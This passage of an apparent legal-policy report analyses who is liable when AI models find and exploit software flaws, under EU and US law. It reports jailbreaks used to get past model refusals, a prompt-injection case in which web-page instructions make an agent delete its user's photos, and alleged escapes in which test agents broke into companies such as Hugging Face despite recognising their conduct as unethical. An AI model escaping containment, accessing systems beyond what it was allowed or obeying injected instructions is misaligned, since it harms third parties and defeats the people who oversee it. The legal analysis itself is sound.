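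The directive does not cover services as such, so a consultant's security review is not a product, though the model the consultant uses is. But a digital service counts as a component if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer controls it. A manufacturer that authorises another company to supply the service has enough control. An accounting firm that builds a hosted chatbot into its program is therefore liable for damage from a defect in the chatbot. The chatbot's provider is liable too, as the component's manufacturer, and the victim can claim the full amount from either.

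Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, charging a price or requiring personal data for unrelated purposes makes the supply commercial. If a company builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. If a criminal runs the same model at home, the victim cannot sue the model's developer under the directive.

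### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a hospital or a software company cannot claim for its own losses, however large. An insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over that person's claim. The injured person need not have bought or used the product.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes from this that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

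Suppose a woman in Hamburg buys a router for her home that its maker put on the market in January 2027. She connects a drive that holds family photos and files from her freelance work. In May, a criminal asks a hosted model, released that February, to examine the router's software. The model finds a zero-day in the login page and writes an exploit. The criminal uses the exploit to get in, wipes the files and ruins the drive.

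| Her loss | Amount | Can she claim it under the directive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovering the family photos | €1,800 | Yes, as private data |
| Replacing the drive | €120 | Yes, because she used it for private purposes as well as work |
| Recreating her clients' files | €2,500 | No, because she used the data professionally |
| Money stolen with a password stored on the drive | €900 | No, as purely financial loss |
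| Replacing the router | €150 | No, as the defective product itself |

She can claim €1,920 of her €5,470. Partial work use does not rule out a claim for property such as the drive, but it does for the data on it. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage no longer applies. If she had kept a free backup of the photos, she would have had no material loss from their deletion. If the criminal had copied them without deleting them, she would have had to rely on data protection law. Whether she can also recover damages for distress depends on German law.

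### The claim against the router's maker

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts apply the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular buyer. A login page that lets in unauthorized users is probably defective by this standard, but not every bug is a defect. A later patch does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

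If the householder shows that the router broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court must presume that the router was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will often count as such rules, but they take effect too late to cover a router that reached the market in January 2027. She can instead point to the security requirements that Wi-Fi routers already have to meet under the EU's rules on radio equipment.

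#### Getting the evidence

The householder has no access to the maker's test results. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. The maker may have to compile new documents. According to Freshfields, ENISA recommends that manufacturers record each vulnerability decision with an assigned owner and a review date. Such a record could show that a delay was sensible, or that the company knew about the login flaw in February and put off fixing it. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries, privilege does not let a company withhold its in-house lawyers' messages.

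If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the router was defective. The court also presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, such as deleted files when the defect lets a stranger log in. If a technically complex case is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the court presumes the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. In a claim about an AI system, she would not have to explain how the system works internally. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this third presumption easier to obtain, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows it. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

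#### The maker's defences

The directive exempts a manufacturer only if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time was not enough to discover the defect. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant, so the fact that nobody knew about the flaw is not a defence.

Vulnerability-finding models make this defence much harder to use. If a publicly available model found the flaw in an afternoon, the flaw was discoverable. The maker would have a better argument if only a restricted model could have found it, because knowledge that a lab shares with 40 selected firms may not be "accessible" to everyone else. Some countries limit the defence, and Finland excludes it.

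A manufacturer can normally also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect was caused by its own software, by updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as it can still supply them. A manufacturer that withholds a necessary security update is liable for the resulting damage, even though the directive does not oblige anyone to issue such updates.

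The criminal's part in the damage does not reduce the maker's liability. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a vulnerability in a product. A court may reduce the householder's compensation if she negligently failed to install a patch. The maker cannot limit its liability to her by contract. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

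### Whether the model is defective too

The householder could also sue the model's provider, but she would have to show that the model itself lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The router's defect does not help her show this.

She has several arguments. The directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, so it does not matter that she had never heard of the model, just as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes can claim against its maker. The public may reasonably expect a company that sells a model able to break into homes to take serious steps to prevent break-ins. Recital 32 refers to a legitimate expectation that software is designed to prevent "hazardous product behaviour". Courts also consider how a manufacturer presents its product, so a provider that advertises its model's refusals raises the standard it has to meet. Reasonably foreseeable use includes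 misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", which could cover the criminal misuse that AI developers already expect.

The provider can reply that the model did what its user asked. The legislators' examples of foreseeable misuse involve workers who lose concentration and children, not people who set out to commit burglary. Recital 46 describes foreseeable use in terms of lawful behaviour, although it does so when explaining a different rule, on obvious malfunctions. The maker of a crowbar is not liable for burglaries committed with it. Router makers also need models that find flaws, so this ability can hardly be a defect in itself.

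This last point is convincing about the model's ability to find flaws, but it doesn't defeat the claim. The householder can accept that the model should have that ability and still argue that its safeguards were defective, because they let an anonymous customer attack a stranger's router. The dispute is then about how good the safeguards have to be. No provider has a model that refuses every harmful request, so the public cannot be entitled to expect perfect safeguards.

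A court would probably not hold a general-purpose model defective merely because one criminal got around its working safeguards. The householder would have a better chance if a simple, widely known trick had bypassed the model's refusals for months and the provider had done nothing. Her chances would be better still if the product were a hacking agent sold to anyone without checks. The rule that a third party's act does not reduce liability would help her in those cases, but only after she had proved the defect.

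Her practical problems may be worse than the legal ones. She has to learn which model the criminal used, but the directive's disclosure rules apply only between the parties to a lawsuit. If she sues the router's maker alone, whether she can get records from the model's provider depends on national law. The provider may also argue that the criminal would have found the same flaw with a competitor's model. Since the router's maker is liable for the whole €1,920, she has little reason to sue the provider unless the router's maker is insolvent or out of reach.

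The law is much simpler when a product harms its own user. If instructions hidden on a web page make an installed agent delete its user's photos, the agent has failed to provide basic safety, and the provider could not use the attacker's involvement as a defence. If the provider is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or any authorised representative it has in the EU.

### Flawed code, missed flaws and escaped models

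In the misuse case, the criminal locks a hospital's records. The hospital cannot claim under the directive for its lost income or the cost of restoring its systems, but a patient whose condition worsens because doctors could not see the records can claim for the injury. The most promising defendant is the maker of the product the criminal exploited to get in, for the same reasons as in the router claim.

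In the coding case, private customers can claim against the software company for a flaw that a model wrote. They might also try to claim against the model's provider, because the directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that becomes part of a product. Generated code fits that definition. However, the legislators did not regard mere source code as a product, and a component's manufacturer is exempt if the defect results from the finished product's design or from the instructions the manufacturer received. The provider would cite the company's request and its decision to ship the code unchecked.

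Claiming that the coding model is itself defective avoids the dispute over components but raises one over what people may expect of the model. Providers tell customers to review the output. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, though it is still part of the product's presentation. If the provider were liable, the software company could seek a contribution from it after paying the victims. The liability cap in the provider's standard terms could not reduce what victims receive, but it might reduce what the company recovers from the provider.

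In the scanning case, there is no claim until the router's flaw harms someone. Under the directive, courts must consider any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. The legislators' example is a smoke alarm, and the rule also fits an AI security app that misses a flaw. A home user could use it against the app's maker if the app reported that the router was safe despite a well-known flaw, but the app would not have to catch every zero-day.

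Model escapes have become more common since the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These victims cannot claim under the directive because they are companies. If an escaped model destroyed a person's private files, that person would have a good argument that the model was defective, because the legislators wrote that a manufacturer should remain liable when it designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour".

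The lab could argue that it never put the model on the market. That defence might not fully succeed, because the directive also covers people who develop a product for their own use, and it applies when someone first uses an unsold product commercially in the EU. A lab that ran its tests in Dublin might meet both conditions, though the legislators had lifts and machinery in mind and a court might not regard a test as commercial use. The directive probably wouldn't cover a lab that ran its tests in California, wherever the victim lived.

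### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022 to help victims who, unlike the householder, have to prove fault. This AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault caused the damage, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. It would also have let them order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Parliament's internal market committee had called the law premature and unnecessary. In December 2025 its legal affairs committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

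The proposal would have helped less in these four cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. Its disclosure power covered only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and being good at hacking does not put a model in that class. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, which would have closed much of this gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), also written for the Parliament, favours liability without fault for a single responsible operator, but again only for high-risk systems.

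The escapes have revived the dispute. In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant to support the proposal, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) also cites an earlier interview in which Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, argued that fines punish companies without compensating victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability law that covers testing and development, while centre-right members oppose new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks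 on their own.

Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses the clearest gap, since the Product Liability Directive covers models on sale much better than models still being tested. A law limited to harm from testing would be narrower than the proposal the Commission withdrew, and it would avoid the difficult question of whether a developer is liable when a paying customer uses its model to commit a crime.

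### Claims for fault under national law

After the withdrawal, fault-based claims depend on each country's own law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The Product Liability Directive leaves these claims intact. Companies can bring them but cannot claim under the directive, so fault-based claims are the main route for a hospital or firm whose systems an escaped model broke into. The claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the loss.

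The results may differ by country. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, and this can include financial loss. The main German provision protects listed interests such as health and property, so a company that lost only income would usually need another ground, such as the breach of a statute meant to protect people in its position. It is unsettled whether any of the AI Act's rules are statutes of that kind.

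A hospital suing a model's provider over a cyberattack would have to identify something the provider should have done, such as acting on weeks of warnings that an account was attacking medical networks. Its case would be weak if the attacker had sent only a few innocent-looking requests from a new account. The provider would also blame the hospital if the hospital had been slow to install patches, and courts commonly reduce compensation when the victim was careless too.

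The companies that were hacked by escaped models have the strongest fault claims. They would be suing over the lab's own conduct, such as leaving an internet connection open during a hacking test, and not over something a customer did with the model. They could also use the lab's published account of what went wrong as evidence. They still might not recover much, because an intrusion that a company never noticed may have cost it little more than the investigation afterwards.

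## Whether US courts would hold a model developer liable for a hack

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim compensation. In the United States, a hacked company can also sue for its own losses, mostly under state law, so the outcome may differ by state. No US court appears to have decided whether a model's developer is liable for a hack. The closest decisions concern a chatbot, gun makers, data breaches and a faulty software update.

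Suppose the criminal in the misuse case uses prompts to get around a hosted model's refusals, then uses the model to break into a hospital in California. The hospital loses $6 million in income from cancelled operations, spends $1.8 million on restoring its records and replaces $200,000 worth of ruined machines. It sues the model's developer for all $8 million.

### Product or service

In most states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for injuries the defect causes, so the victim has to prove the defect but not negligence. If a service causes the harm, the victim usually has to prove negligence. The hospital could bring both claims, but it would prefer strict liability because it knows little about how the developer built and tested the model.

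Courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that strict liability did not apply to the book's contents.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app he had been using. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

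Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places the decision in a trend, which began with social media cases, toward judging software by how it functions. But a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one came before anyone had proved the facts. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not admit liability in the filings that Fortune (2026) describes.

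If the model only explained a flaw and the criminal did the rest, the hospital's claim would look like the one over the mushroom book. The claim would be much stronger if an agent had carried out the attack itself, because the harm would then come from what the software did rather than from what a reader learned.

*Garcia* also matters for developers whose models run inside other companies' products. The judge accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker because the mother alleged that it had contributed technology to the app and tailored its cloud services to the app maker's needs. An allegation that the app used technology similar to Google's would not have been enough. A developer whose engineers help build a customer's product therefore takes a greater risk than one that only sells standard access.

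### Design and warnings

California is a good place for the hospital to argue that the model's design was defective. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. There, the hospital might propose identity checks for customers who want working exploits, or monitoring that suspends accounts used to attack medical networks.

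The developer would reply that stricter safeguards would also block security staff, including the hospital's own. That is a weak objection to identity checks, since verified security staff could still get help.

As in the EU, the developer could argue that the criminal could have done as well with another model, so the hospital needs the records of what the criminal typed into the developer's model. US courts can order companies that nobody is suing to hand over evidence, so the hospital could seek the records while suing only the maker of the product the criminal broke in through. The developer may object that federal privacy law protects the contents of its customers' messages.

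A claim about inadequate warnings would be weak in the misuse case, since the criminal would ignore a warning and the hospital would never see it. Warnings matter more in the coding case, where the developer's standard advice to review the code is a strong defence against a claim over an ordinary mistake. That advice might not be enough if the developer knew that its model kept making one particular mistake and did not warn users about it.

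### A duty to a stranger

To prove negligence, the hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court said a duty can still arise if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or if the defendant's acts increased the danger. The hospital has no relationship with the developer, so it would argue that supplying the model increased the danger.

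The judge in *Garcia* applied a generous version of this idea from Florida law, under which a business owes a duty if it creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control that risk. The judge found it sufficient that the mother had alleged the company released its app despite knowing the dangers.

New York's highest court took a much narrower view in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). It held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegal handguns, because it considered the makers too remote from the shootings. The court's position on negligence has not changed, although in 2021 state legislators made it easier to sue gun companies.

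A gun maker has no contact with its guns after selling them, whereas the developer of a hosted model handles every request and can refuse it or close the account. The comparison with guns fits open-weight models much better, because their developers cannot supervise users after release.

Lawsuits over shootings have already raised the question of what a developer must do about dangerous users. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 attack at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which it says OpenAI could have prevented by warning police, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A ruling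 that developers must act on what they see in customers' conversations would also help hacked companies that sue developers.

### The criminal's part

Even a careless developer can escape liability if the criminal's act is a superseding cause, meaning one so independent that the law holds only the criminal responsible. Courts are less likely to accept this defence if the defendant should have guarded against that crime. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the hackers' crime did not excuse the employer, because the crime was foreseeable.

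But the employer in *Dittman* had collected the stolen data itself, so the decision is more useful to patients suing the hospital than to the hospital suing the developer.

The criminal's share of the blame can also reduce what the developer pays. In some states, a jury divides responsibility among everyone involved, including the criminal, and each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury there assigned 70% to the criminal, 20% to the hospital for patching slowly and 10% to the developer, the developer would pay the hospital $800,000 of an $8 million loss.

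The hospital could instead claim that the developer aided the criminal, but the US Supreme Court has made such claims difficult. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that dealers sold to traffickers. The Court unanimously ruled for the manufacturers, because knowing that some dealers broke the law and failing to stop them did not amount to taking part in the crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court ruled similarly for social media companies whose services terrorists used in the same way as other users.

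Both decisions are still good law. A developer that offers the same model to everyone would rely on them, but it could not do so if it had customised a hacking agent for a gang it knew to be criminal.

*Smith & Wesson* does less to protect developers against negligence claims. The case depended on an exception to a 2005 federal law that bars most lawsuits against gun companies over criminal misuse of their products, and no similar law protects AI developers. The Court also did not decide whether the traffickers' crimes broke the chain of causation.

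### Losses without physical damage

The economic loss rule could prevent the hospital from recovering most of its losses even if it wins every other point. Under this rule, a negligent company usually does not have to pay for financial losses that don't result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away. The businesses could not recover their lost income, and the decision is still the law in California.

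The hospital can claim the $200,000 for its machines. The rest depends on whether locked records count as damaged property. If they do, the hospital can claim the cost of restoring them and probably the $6 million in income it lost as a result. If they do not, it may get only 2.5% of what it asked for.

Courts have not settled whether the hospital's records count as property. In *EMOI Services v. Owners Insurance* (2022), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a policy covering physical loss did not cover a ransomware attack on software, but that case concerned an insurance contract. In Pennsylvania, the hospital might not need the records to count as property, because *Dittman* allowed claims for purely financial loss where the defendant had breached a duty that did not come from a contract. A patient injured because doctors could not see the records would not need them to count as property in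 any state.

### Contracts, Section 230 and free speech

The hospital never agreed to the developer's terms, so the liability cap in those terms doesn't bind it. A software company in the coding case did agree, and *Delta v. CrowdStrike* suggests how its lawsuit might fare. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights as a result and sued for $500 million.

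The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence, computer trespass, and a narrowed version of fraud. She noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. But Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she applied the economic loss rule, reasoning that two sophisticated companies could have contracted around the rule. The remaining claims moved to discovery, where the parties exchange evidence.

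CrowdStrike's side expects to owe single-digit millions at most, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of Delta's claim. Gross negligence matters because in many states a contract cannot protect a company from liability for it. A software company could therefore try to avoid a developer's liability cap if the developer had released a coding agent without testing it at all, but not if a well-tested agent had left out one access check.

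Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A developer could argue that its model only recombines its training data and the user's request. This argument is weak if the model wrote the exploit, because a service loses protection for unlawful content that it helps to create, as a federal appeals court held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Section 230 also does not protect a company from every claim about its own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court let parents sue over a photo filter that displayed the user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast.

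The developer might also invoke the First Amendment. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. An explanation of a flaw has a stronger claim to protection than an exploit that an agent runs, because courts have let the government restrict what code does even when the code itself counts as speech.

### When no outside criminal is involved

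In the escape case, no criminal comes between the lab and the victim, so the lab cannot blame anyone else for the attack. The lab also created the danger, which gives the court a much simpler reason to find a duty. The victim can sue over how the lab ran its test, so it does not have to prove that the model was a product or that its design was defective. The victim has signed no contract with the lab, and Section 230 is irrelevant because nobody else provided the harmful content.

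Labs will also find it harder to call an escape unforeseeable as the list of incidents grows. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

As in Europe, the victim may have lost little more than the cost of an investigation, say $20,000, and the economic loss rule could prevent it from recovering even that in a negligence claim. Computer crime laws can let a victim recover the cost of responding to a break-in, but they require more than carelessness.

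| Legal basis | What the defendant must have done | Who can claim damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (federal) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Usually a victim that lost at least $5,000 within a year |
| California Penal Code section 502 | Knowingly accessed a computer without permission, or knowingly caused such access | The owner or lessee of the computer or data |
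| Trespass to chattels (California common law) | Intentionally interfered with a computer system and impaired it | Whoever owns or possesses the system |

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a defendant must intend the unauthorised access, though not always the damage. A lab that leaves an internet connection open by mistake does not intend its model to enter someone else's network. The Act also bars civil claims for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". This blocks the most obvious use of the Act against a developer in the coding case and in most versions of the misuse case.

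A victim could argue that the lab intended the access because it told the model to hack. The lab would answer that it authorised attacks only on test machines. The victim's argument would be stronger if staff realised the model was attacking a real company and let it continue, since courts often treat people as intending a result they know is practically certain. California's law is easier to satisfy because it requires only knowledge and expressly covers someone who causes the access.

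### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI under California's law on 29 September 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access to Hugging Face "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth about something one believes is probably happening.

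LASST's best evidence on knowledge may be the order of events before the break-in. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet that gives a detailed account of the complaint, reports these allegations:

- Agents reached the internet by 26 May through an internal software tool, and took administrator control of the tool on 26 June.
- OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.
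- About 700 agents took part in the break-in on 10 and 11 July.

If staff understood on 5 July that the agents had taken over the tool, resuming the tests two days later looks at least reckless. But knowing that agents could reach the internet is different from knowing that they would enter Hugging Face. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack.

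LASST also cites reasoning in which some agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If a court attributed the agents' knowledge to the company, LASST would need little evidence of what the staff knew. That would be a large step, because courts normally look for knowledge in people.

California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, stops a developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer can still contest causation and foreseeability, and the plaintiff still has to prove every element of its claim, including knowledge.

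LASST has a further difficulty because it did not own the hacked computers. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

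California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, a doctrine that lets governments act against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

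A nuisance claim suits the facts better than a hacking claim because the state can focus on OpenAI's testing practices and does not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. California courts have also accepted nuisance claims against companies whose products caused widespread harm. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. The state will probably have to show that OpenAI had similar knowledge, which explains why so much of the complaint concerns what the company knew about its models and its test environment.

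Both suits are at an early stage, and neither would compensate Hugging Face, which could bring its own claim under section 502. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that OpenAI already faced lawsuits in eight states, but these concern other harms, such as dangerous medical advice.

### Proposals to change the law

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would solve several of the hospital's problems. It would class AI systems as products, let victims sue developers in federal court and count financial injury as harm. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could introduce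 it again.

State legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable to people who had not used the model, mainly for harm that the user neither intended nor could have expected. Harm from a model's escape fits that description well. A committee held the bill for further study.

California's SB 813, which stalled in committee, would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, a bill OpenAI supported that would shield developers from liability for disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered only disasters above high thresholds, such as $1 billion in property damage, so it would not have affected the hospital's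 claim.

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the best-known scholarly case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts could treat the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which a company is liable for harm even if it was careful. He also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, because a developer could not pay for the disaster itself.

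This reasoning fits the escapes, where the victims' losses were small compared with what might have happened. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A company that spent $20,000 on an investigation could usually win at most about $180,000 in punitive damages, which is very little to a large lab.

The main criticism of strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while earning only part of the benefit. A model that helps thousands of companies repair their software creates far more value than its developer collects in fees, so a developer facing every hacking claim might withhold it from defenders. The criticism is much weaker for harm done during testing, because a lab can avoid that liability by containing its tests better, without withholding the model from defenders.

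## Laws that regulate the hacking ability of AI models directly

Victims can sue only after an attack, and product security laws mostly protect a product's own users. The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires a model provider to reduce the danger its model poses to people who don't use it before anyone is harmed. California has a narrower law, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements and, for a few weeks in June 2026, on export controls.

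### The Commission's plan and the missing blueprint

In its July action plan, the European Commission left cyber misuse of AI models to the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the plan would come with no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) also concludes that the plan creates no new legal obligations.

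Providers choose which organisations may use their strongest hacking models, and European bodies have had trouble getting access. ENISA obtained restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview only after intense lobbying from Brussels, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission and ENISA therefore promised a "European Blueprint" for access by the end of 2026, which is the plan's most important promise. The blueprint should set criteria for which public authorities, infrastructure operators and security firms qualify, and how securely they must handle their access. It should also cover what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign government cuts access off. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published the blueprint.

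The blueprint will be voluntary, and its purpose is to give more organisations access to hacking models. It could still affect the case in which a criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's records, because the Commission wants it to identify safeguards that providers of the most powerful models can adopt. Once official guidance explains how to vet customers, a provider that sells exploit-writing help to anyone will find it harder to argue that it took adequate precautions under the AI Act.

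### Which providers the AI Act covers

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It applies to both hosted and downloadable models, so a provider cannot avoid it by offering its model only through a browser. Its application also does not depend on whether weights are computer code.

The duties that concern hacking apply only to systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, capability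 test results and the model's reach in the EU market, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an article from the law firm WilmerHale.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't become its provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company becomes the provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use more than 2 × 10^25, which few start-ups could afford.

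The systemic-risk duties do not apply to integrators, such as a software firm that adds a hosted chatbot to its accounting program, or to deployers, such as a consultant who uses a model to scan a router.

### What they have to do

Article 55 contains four duties for providers of systemic-risk models.

| Duty | What it could mean for a model that can hack |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards | Measure how well it finds and exploits flaws, and how easily users get past its refusals |
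| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Estimate how much the model would help criminals, and restrict or monitor its use accordingly |
| Track and report serious incidents | Tell the Commission's AI Office when the model plays a part in a serious attack |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Prevent thieves from copying the weights |

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists offensive cyber capabilities, including help with discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, among the systemic risks. The Act therefore treats skill at hacking as a risk in itself, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not. Under recital 115, providers protecting a model should consider the circumvention of safety measures, such as by jailbreaks, as well as theft. A provider whose refusals fail against a well-known trick could be in breach of the AI Act even if the trick is not a "vulnerability" under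 the Cyber Resilience Act.

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risk, but not to make their models bad at finding flaws. Under the Act, they can choose between training the model to refuse, checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious use. They also do not need a licence. The European Commission (2026) stressed when it presented its plan that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they reach the EU market. The provider arranges the evaluation, and no authority has to approve the result.

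### How the Code of Practice treats cyber offence

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other providers have to show compliance another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Signatories must assess four risks, whatever their model is for. One is cyber offence, which the Code describes as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model contributes to this risk if it makes attacks much easier for people with little skill or makes skilled attackers much more effective. Another of the four risks, loss of control, fits the escape case.

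For each risk, the signatory defines levels of capability and decides in advance which safeguards each level requires. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it should withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. It must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model, and it gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks at release. Staged access, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, is one of the Code's examples of a safeguard.

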